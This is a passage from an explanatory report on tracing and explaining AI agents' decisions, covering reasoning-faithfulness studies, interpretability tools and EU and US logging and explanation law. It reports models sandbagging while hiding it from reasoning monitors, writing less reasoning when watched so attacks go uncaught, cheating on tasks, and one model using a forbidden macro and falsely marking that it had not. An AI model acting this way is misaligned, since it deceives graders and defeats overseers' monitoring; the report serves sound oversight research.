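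#### Necessary reasoning can still omit what mattered

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a gap in this argument. They gave four small and medium-sized open models hard tasks, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease from patient records. To measure the influence of one fact, such as the patient's sex, they ran each case many times with the fact and many times without it, and computed

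*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

Here *p*₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the fact in the record and *p*₀ is the share without it. Suppose the model is right in 50 of 100 runs when the record includes the patient's sex and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of the 50 correct diagnoses, or 20%, depended on the patient's sex. If the reasoning mentions that influence less often than this, it leaves out something important.

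The researchers then looked only at cases in which the model was right less than 1% of the time without reasoning, so the reasoning can't have been a justification for an answer the model already had. Even in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and a clinical attribute at least 24%, and the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

This is possible because a task can require written reasoning for some parts but not others. A model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, then account for the patient's age in a single step that it doesn't write down. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to become reliable only when what a monitor is looking for itself takes many consecutive steps. They haven't tested this, but it would reconcile their results with Astra's failure to hide long calculations.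 It would be hard for a model to leave a complicated plot out of its text, but it could easily omit a bias or a quick assumption, such as reading 4800 as dollars.

### The newest models reveal less

The argument from hard tasks applies to fewer tasks as models get better at working without written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

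OpenAI also reports a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's reasoning reveals, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decrease came from Astra's reasoning being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed but persisted in some tests. In one of them, a patient's opinion changed the model's answers to health questions, but the reasons in its written reasoning seemed unrelated to that opinion. Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed those mentions.

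Astra also has much more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and it still answered the question correctly.

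That question was easy enough to answer without reasoning. The results were more worrying when OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Reasoning matters most for catching this kind of misconduct, because the wrong answers look like ordinary ignorance.

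OpenAI had requested most of these failures, and it found that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. But in one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write much less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks on a decoy system. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack.

Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still readable and it has no more control over that reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro had. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is one of the best at controlling its reasoning among the models the company has tested. It had already reported that Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about being graded without putting that reasoning into words.

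In about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on "unfaithful thinking" and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic's measure is narrower than faithfulness as the term is used here. It counts reasoning that would surprise, in an important way, someone who had seen only the model's visible output, so a model scores well if its reasoning and answer both omit the same influence. Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests.

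### How training shapes the text

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding good results, and the reward can change the wording of the reasoning as well as the behavior. Suppose a grader penalizes any reasoning that mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the grader can't distinguish the two.

*Reward Misspecification* lists other ways the same problem can arise. The reasoning may reach the grader by accident. Even if it doesn't, the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to write presentable answers may also make its reasoning more presentable. OpenAI is fairly confident that nobody graded Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during training. The company is still investigating why.

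Training can also teach a model to use a shortcut without teaching it to mention it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for answers that exploited hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time, Young reports.

Some trading models learn to write investment theses because their training rewards it. Ren and colleagues conclude that such a thesis isn't a record of how the model reached its decision. The thesis could still be accurate, but being well written isn't evidence that it is.

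A model that is open about its aims may still give unfaithful reasoning. In an experiment on price collusion that Ren and colleagues describe, the model that colluded most openly stated its intention to cooperate, but its reasoning was unfaithful. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. A supervisor who searched the reasoning for admissions might catch the first model but miss the second, so she would have to look at the prices to find both.

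### What the customer receives

In the studies discussed so far, the researchers could mostly read the model's full reasoning, but a company that rents a model often can't. Davies and Bearman say developers withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares what four large providers returned as of May 2026, and *A False Average* (2026) reports a test of 55 models through a service that resells access to them. Together they give this picture:

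| Provider | What the customer's program receives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, plus the full reasoning in encrypted form |
| xAI | A summary, plus the full reasoning in encrypted form |
| Google (Vertex AI) | A signed code; the full text appears only in Google's own console |
| Amazon (Bedrock) | Whatever the model's original provider supplies |
| Anthropic | The full text, according to both studies |
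| Open-weight models | The full text |

The entry for Anthropic is disputed. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude returned only a summary and that the hidden reasoning was about five times as long. The studies may have used different models or settings. A customer can check whether the text they receive is a summary by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reports. For example, a 400-token text is a summary if the provider reports 2,000 reasoning tokens.

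The trace may explain the kettle refund only if it contains the model's full reasoning rather than a summary. Suppose the full reasoning included "4800 could be cents, but the tool doesn't say. I'll assume dollars," and the summary read "Checked the order total and prepared the refund." An engineer with the full text would know within seconds that the missing unit had played a part. With only the summary, the engineer would probably think the agent had never considered the unit. A cheaper model usually writes the summary, so an omission may come from either model.

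Sometimes the model's written reasoning is unavailable. *A False Average* includes 38 runs in which a Claude Opus model cheated on its task, and in 15 of them the interface never returned any reasoning. The log should therefore state whether each reasoning field holds the full text, a summary, encrypted text or nothing. Otherwise a reviewer might assume a blank field means the agent acted without reasoning. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logs credits a system with recording reasoning only if the agent explicitly exposed some.

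It's also worth storing the reasoning separately from the comments an agent makes to its user as it works. In another test in *A False Average*, a monitor caught 106 of 108 cheating runs when it read the hidden reasoning, some of which was summarised, and 97 when it read the comments, which the researchers had reworded. The comparison is biased towards the reasoning because the researchers reworded only the comments.

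Under Google's arrangement, a team that sees complete reasoning while testing an agent in the console could wrongly assume that its production log will contain the same. Customers who receive encrypted reasoning need the provider's help to read it. Outside evaluators sometimes get more access than customers. METR received raw reasoning from several developers for a risk assessment, under agreed terms. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing but couldn't see Sol's, so on some measures it had to compare Astra with an older model.

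### Using the reasoning in an investigation

Statements in a model's written reasoning are better evidence of why it acted than omissions are. If an agent writes that it will get around a spending limit and then does so, a reviewer has good grounds to treat the breach as deliberate. If the reasoning doesn't mention the limit, the agent may have overlooked it, or may have known about it and not written it down.

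With the full reasoning from the kettle refund, the engineer could treat "I'll assume dollars" as a hypothesis about the cause of the error. She could check whether the tool's description left out the unit and, if it did, add the unit and rerun the case. In the invented reruns described earlier, this cut wrong refunds from 18 in 20 to 1 in 20. She should also test influences that the reasoning doesn't mention, for example by replacing the customer's angry message with a polite one.

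The medical study's formula shows how much such reruns can establish about one decision. For the missing unit, *R* is (0.90 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90, or 94%. If those rates are accurate, at least 94% of wrong refunds in this situation depend on the missing unit, so the engineer can be fairly confident that this one did. But if a patient's sex influenced at least 19% of diagnoses like hers, reruns can't show whether hers was one of them, and the model's reasoning probably won't mention it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that settling such cases will require methods that examine the computation inside the model.

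## Can tools show what the model was computing?

When the agent read `total: 4800` and wrote "$4,800", its choice resulted from a long series of calculations on the provider's computers. Nobody has to store the intermediate results, called activations, because anyone with the model's weights (parameters) can feed it the same text again and get almost exactly the same values. The hard part is working out what they mean. Researchers have tried splitting activations into parts that people can label, tracing how those parts contribute to an answer, and training a second model to describe activations in words.

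### Why activations are hard to read

A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, rather than to a single concept such as "dollars" or "cents". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as a likely reason. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

In a network with only two neurons and three concepts, "refund" might be the pattern (1, 0), "cents" (0, 1) and "angry customer" (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activations are 0.6 and 0.8, the customer may be angry, or the text may be about a refund in cents.

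A sparse autoencoder chooses between such readings by assuming that only a few concepts are present at once. It is a small network that converts a list of activations *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from them:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

Here *dᵢ* is the pattern for feature *i*. Training typically penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the total strength of the active features. "Angry customer" alone rebuilds (0.6, 0.8) perfectly with a total strength of 1. "Refund" and "cents" together need 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 to do the same, so the autoencoder uses "angry customer", which is usually the better guess but can be wrong.

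Training also finds the patterns without labels, so people name each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled features even in simple arithmetic. They took one to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features can also be narrower than the concept a person has in mind. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active in all twelve.

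An engineer with such a list could check whether "cents" was active when the model read the order total. She still wouldn't know whether it affected the payment, because a model can represent something without using it.

### Tracing a single answer

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a way to trace how features act on one another, called an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues build one like this:

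1. **Make a readable stand-in.** A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. The researchers train features to reproduce the output of the neuron layers. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.
2. **Fit it to one prompt.** They add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the stand-in and the real model, and copy the attention patterns from the real model. The stand-in now gives exactly the same output on this prompt.
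3. **Calculate the influences.** The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's strength times the weight of the connection. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
4. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Keeping only the influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior the graph explains.
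5. **Group and label.** Analysts combine features that play the same role, mostly by hand.
6. **Test it on the real model.** They suppress a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the paper's graph of the computation, "Dallas" features drive "Texas" features, "capital" features drive "say a capital" features, and both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut that bypasses "Texas".

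Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step was real, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have produced the capital of California.

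### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small part of the model's computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The model call that misread the total in the kettle refund had a much longer input, of 1,322 tokens.

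A graph also explains only one output token. For the kettle, the engineer would probably choose the dollar sign in "The order total is $4,800".

She might then find that the graph leaves out the important part of the computation, because it takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The refund also depended on attention, which carried information from the order record to a later sentence.

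Graphs also normally show only active features. If the model treated 4800 as dollars partly because a feature for cents stayed inactive, the graph would omit that part of the explanation. An analyst can add the feature, but only if she already suspects it matters.

Error nodes are another problem because nobody can interpret them. In a smaller model, the stand-in without error nodes chose the same next token as the real model on only half of the test prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the model's refusal.

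The mechanisms shown in the graph may also differ from those in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

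### Turning activations into sentences

Newer methods produce text instead of a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a pair of models trained together. The first turns the activations at one token into a few short paragraphs. The second tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. Both learn from how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

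A good score doesn't guarantee that the text is true, since the two models could in theory develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations were related to what the model did next. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the explanation suggested it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the explanation. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

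In one of their cases, which resembles the kettle refund, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this. Words about deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

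#### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a "substantial rate" of false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate hardly changed during training. For a passage on Korean historical records, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

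If an explanation mentions a chronicle that isn't in the original text, anyone with the text can catch the error, but there is no such check for a claim that the model suspected the total was in cents. The researchers therefore treat the explanations as hypotheses and look for independent evidence. For example, explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English while their replies had not.

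In another test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data that had planted the motive, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% without them. The explanations helped, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

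### Asking questions about activations

If the engineer already has a question, she could use an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them, such as "Did the model consider that the total might be in cents?" Training one takes fairly little computing. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million examples, and training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. By comparison, the main stage of training a pair of explanation models for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 processors, or 576 processor-hours.

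The disadvantage is that the question gives the oracle a hint. If the engineer asks about cents, the oracle can write a plausible sentence about cents whatever the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, when asked about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. The researchers' simple training recipe probably made this worse.

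*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Another group reduced the number of made-up answers by asking several times and keeping only answers that agreed often enough.

A "no" from an oracle is also weak evidence, because the activations may contain information that the oracle can't put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

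### Finding personal data at Rakuten

One use of sparse autoencoders has gone into production. The Japanese technology company Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a system for this with Rakuten and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025).

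The system runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in pieces of up to 128 tokens. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations at each token into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses these to label the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Goodfire could not train on real customers' data for privacy reasons, so it trained the classifier on artificial messages. The classifier performed better on real messages than probes that used the raw activations.

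Goodfire measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real items a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The classifier scored 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find personal data. Large language models did about as well as the classifier but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

The case for the autoencoder itself is weaker. A smaller language model that Goodfire trained specifically for the task found as many exact matches and more partial ones. Goodfire acknowledges that most earlier studies found no advantage in using autoencoder features over raw activations.

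Detecting a feature in this way doesn't explain a decision. If the system flags a phone number, Rakuten learns that the message contains one, but not why an agent later gave the number to a courier. The activations come from Llama, which reads the message separately from the agent's model. A company can therefore use the technique without the weights of its main model, but the technique can't reveal what that model computed.

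### How close is this to live use?

The methods differ most in how much work one decision takes and how much of a run they can cover:

| Method | Work per decision | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features with a classifier (Rakuten) | One pass through a small model | Every message | F1 score of 96% |
| Attribution graph | A few hours of an analyst's time | One output token, after a prompt of tens of words | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts |
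| Activations turned into sentences | About 500 tokens of text for each token read | Impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens | False details at a "substantial rate" |
| Activation oracle | One answer per question | Up to 2,048 tokens in a recent study | About half of free-text answers too generic to check in one test |

Only the first is ready to screen every decision while a customer waits. Translating every token of the kettle's faulty model call would produce nearly 700,000 tokens of explanation. An engineer could translate only the ten tokens around the dollar sign, producing about 5,000 tokens, but she has to know which tokens to pick.

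Reading tokens chosen at random can miss the important ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each response to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. In one scenario, this method detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because few of the chosen tokens came from the relevant sentences.

An activation oracle could answer a single question quickly, but its coverage is also limited. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the oracle read at most 2,048 tokens of each transcript, which is enough for the kettle call but not for the long transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face.

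#### Who has the weights

All of these methods need the weights of the model whose activations they read. The tools for open-weight models are freely available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for attribution graphs, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic has also released explanation models for several open models.

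The kettle shop rents its model, so only the provider could run such an analysis. The provider would need the complete text of the call, including any hidden reasoning, and the exact version of the model. The shop could trace an open model that makes the same mistake, but the two models might make it for different reasons.

Even official investigators can lack access to the model. Henry points out that METR could not query the main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The published reports mention no analysis of that model's activations. For an important decision, someone therefore has to keep the log and also keep the model in working order.

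### Will it become an audit tool?

Anthropic's researchers have argued since 2025 that tools can show what a model was computing, and their best evidence comes from cases in which the model's own account was wrong or incomplete. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, but the attribution graph showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. In a later case, researchers told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable falsely indicating that it hadn't. Explanations of its activations suggested that it meant to mislead whoever graded the work, although it never wrote this down. Anthropic used this method of explaining activations in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before their release.

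The argument has become more urgent as models solve more problems without written reasoning. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. He expects investigators will need to inspect models' internals both to catch misbehavior as it happens and to find its causes afterwards.

Some of the doubters build these tools. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. In a passage Henry quotes, the team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, agents and long chains of thought. It had also published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The graph results support this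 view, since only a quarter of prompts gave satisfying graphs and those prompts were all far simpler than an agent's run.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's change of course, the speaker praises Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises tests. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much detail is worth pursuing. For now, the evidence supports the narrower goal. Inspecting models' internals has given investigators useful leads in selected cases, but the published methods are too slow or too unreliable to provide a trustworthy explanation for every contested refund.

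## What do laws require to be recorded and explained?

The legal duties that bear on a single decision are to keep logs, report serious incidents, explain the decision to the person it affects, and give authorities access to records and systems. These duties mostly require something simpler than an account of the model's computation. Meeting one doesn't mean meeting the others. For example, a lender with a perfect log of a loan refusal may still be unable to tell the applicant why it refused her.

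### What the EU's AI Act covers, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes all four duties. It divides them between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission has told companies that the Act's general definitions are broad enough to include them.

The duties on logs, incidents and explanations apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines through two lists. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and mainly covers AI used as a safety component of a product. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, border control and judging whether a person is creditworthy. A lender's scoring model is therefore high-risk, but the kettle shop's refund agent isn't, even if it overpays by large amounts. While preparing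 its proposal, the Commission expected about 85% of AI systems to face no requirements.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The amending regulation moved the start date for Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The start date for Annex I moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The wording of the five articles most relevant here did not change.

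| Article | Who must act | Duty | Start for Annex III uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and monitor the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper |
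| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The EU didn't change the start date of the chapter containing Articles 73 and 86. But these two articles cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Until then, Articles 73 and 86 probably have no practical effect.

The Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private lender that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could stay outside the Act for years.

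### What the logs must contain

The central logging rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It must record events that help people notice when it may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider track its performance after sale, and help the deployer monitor it. These purposes do not include reconstructing a single decision for the person affected.

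For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields to record. OpenTelemetry's default settings produce a trace without the messages and amounts, and it is unclear whether that would be enough for a loan agent. A provider could argue that times, model versions, scores and errors are sufficient to monitor the system. An authority could reply that nobody can recognise a dangerous misreading of an applicant's income without seeing the income.

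The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. For these systems the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database against which the system checked the input;
- the input that produced a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

A court could use these entries to establish which photograph led the police to a suspect and which officers confirmed the match, but not why the system matched the two faces.

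Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* limits the deployer's duty to logs "under their control", and Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records financial law already requires.

When a lender builds its system on a rented model, the model's vendor may control the hidden reasoning, and neither the lender nor the maker of the lending software can keep text it never receives. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Under the July amendments, breaching this duty can lead to fines. A provider could use the agreement to demand exact model versions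 and a warning before the vendor withdraws one.

#### The unfinished standards

Two technical standards should eventually make Article 12 more precise. One of them, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard on AI system logging that describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the recorded information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, and StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* still lists it as a final draft.

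Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. The standards bodies circulated it for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft includes ISO/IEC 24970 in its requirements and organises events by the purposes in Article 12. It also has headings on storage, log protection and privacy, which Article 12 doesn't mention. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its data or performance, from changes in its users or surroundings.

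The European standard matters more for compliance because, if the EU adopts it as a "harmonised" standard, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. For now, companies that want to prepare have to use drafts that may change.

### Reporting an incident before anyone knows the cause

A serious incident under the AI Act is a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report it as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* sets these outer limits, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

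- 15 days in general;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

The phrase "reasonable likelihood" fits what tracing can show. If an AI system that manages part of a gas network closes the wrong valve, the trace may show within minutes that the system sent the command. Finding out whether a sensor reading, the model or an operator's instruction was at fault could take weeks of replays. The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

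Article 73 also bars the provider from altering the system during its investigation in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. Engineers can rerun the case on a copy, but changing a field name in the live system to see whether the problem disappears could break the rule. The rule applies to the provider of the high-risk system, so a separate company that supplies the underlying model could still replace it on schedule and destroy evidence of the causes.

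The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### What authorities can demand

Once the high-risk rules apply, authorities will be able to ask providers for the logs under their control. The July amendments also gave strong powers to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. It now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would normally supervise an AI company's own coding agent, while a national authority would normally supervise a lender's agent built on another company's model.

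The AI Office can order operators to give it access to their systems, explain those systems, and retain any data and documents it needs to check compliance. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and record the answers. A company that refuses an inspection risks penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal.

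This kind of access provides more than a log does. Only the provider of a closed model can rerun an old case on the same weights or examine the activations, and the AI Office's power to demand access and explanations is probably broad enough to cover both. But a retention order can't recover text that a company has already deleted, and a general explanation of how a system works may not explain why it refused a particular applicant.

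### Explaining a decision to the person affected

#### The European right

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk AI system's output. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It applies when a decision has legal effects on a person, or affects them similarly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

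A good trace can supply most of the first half by showing, for example, that the system scored an application 41, that the lender's threshold was 50, and that an employee looked at the result and confirmed the refusal. The second half is harder. The trace may contain all the "main elements" if the term means the information the lender considered. But if it means the information that determined the outcome, the lender also has to compare the result with what would have happened if that information had been different.

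Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and data-protection law often does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. That person can generally ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the company normally has a month to answer. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect.

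Article 86 could still help when a person makes the decision after reading an AI system's recommendation, since the GDPR's rule covers only solely automated decisions. However, the GDPR can also cover some of these cases, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

In 2025 the same court ruled that an explanation must describe the procedure the company actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand how it used her data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be sufficient, as a counterfactual explanation does. A lender can calculate this within seconds for a conventional scoring model, but for an agent that reads bank statements and writes an assessment, it would have to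 rerun the application many times with altered figures.

#### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Failing to reach the lender's required score is not an acceptable reason.

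The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason.

For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way to choose the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose she scores 30 points for income and 20 for debt:

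| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Debt | 20 | 45 | 46 |

She is 25 points short on debt and 10 on income compared with applicants who just passed, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 30 points short on income and 26 on debt, so the main reason is income. Regulation B allows either letter, so the stated reason can depend on the comparison group, as Shapley values do. Someone who wants to pass next time would learn more from the letter that cites debt.

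A language model doesn't award points for each factor, so neither method works directly. Using the model's written reasoning to explain a refusal is risky, because that reasoning can leave out an influence, as it did with patients' sex in the medical experiments by Bürger and colleagues. If an applicant's postcode influenced a loan agent in the same way, the agent's account would leave out a principal reason. The lender would then send an inaccurate notice, even though every entry in its log was authentic.

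A lender can reduce the risk by using a conventional scoring model to make the decision and the language model only to collect documents. The trace then shows what the language model collected, and established methods can identify the factors behind the score. If the lender wants the language model to decide, it should expect to test the model's stated reasons by changing the relevant entries and rerunning the case.

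### Keeping less, for less time

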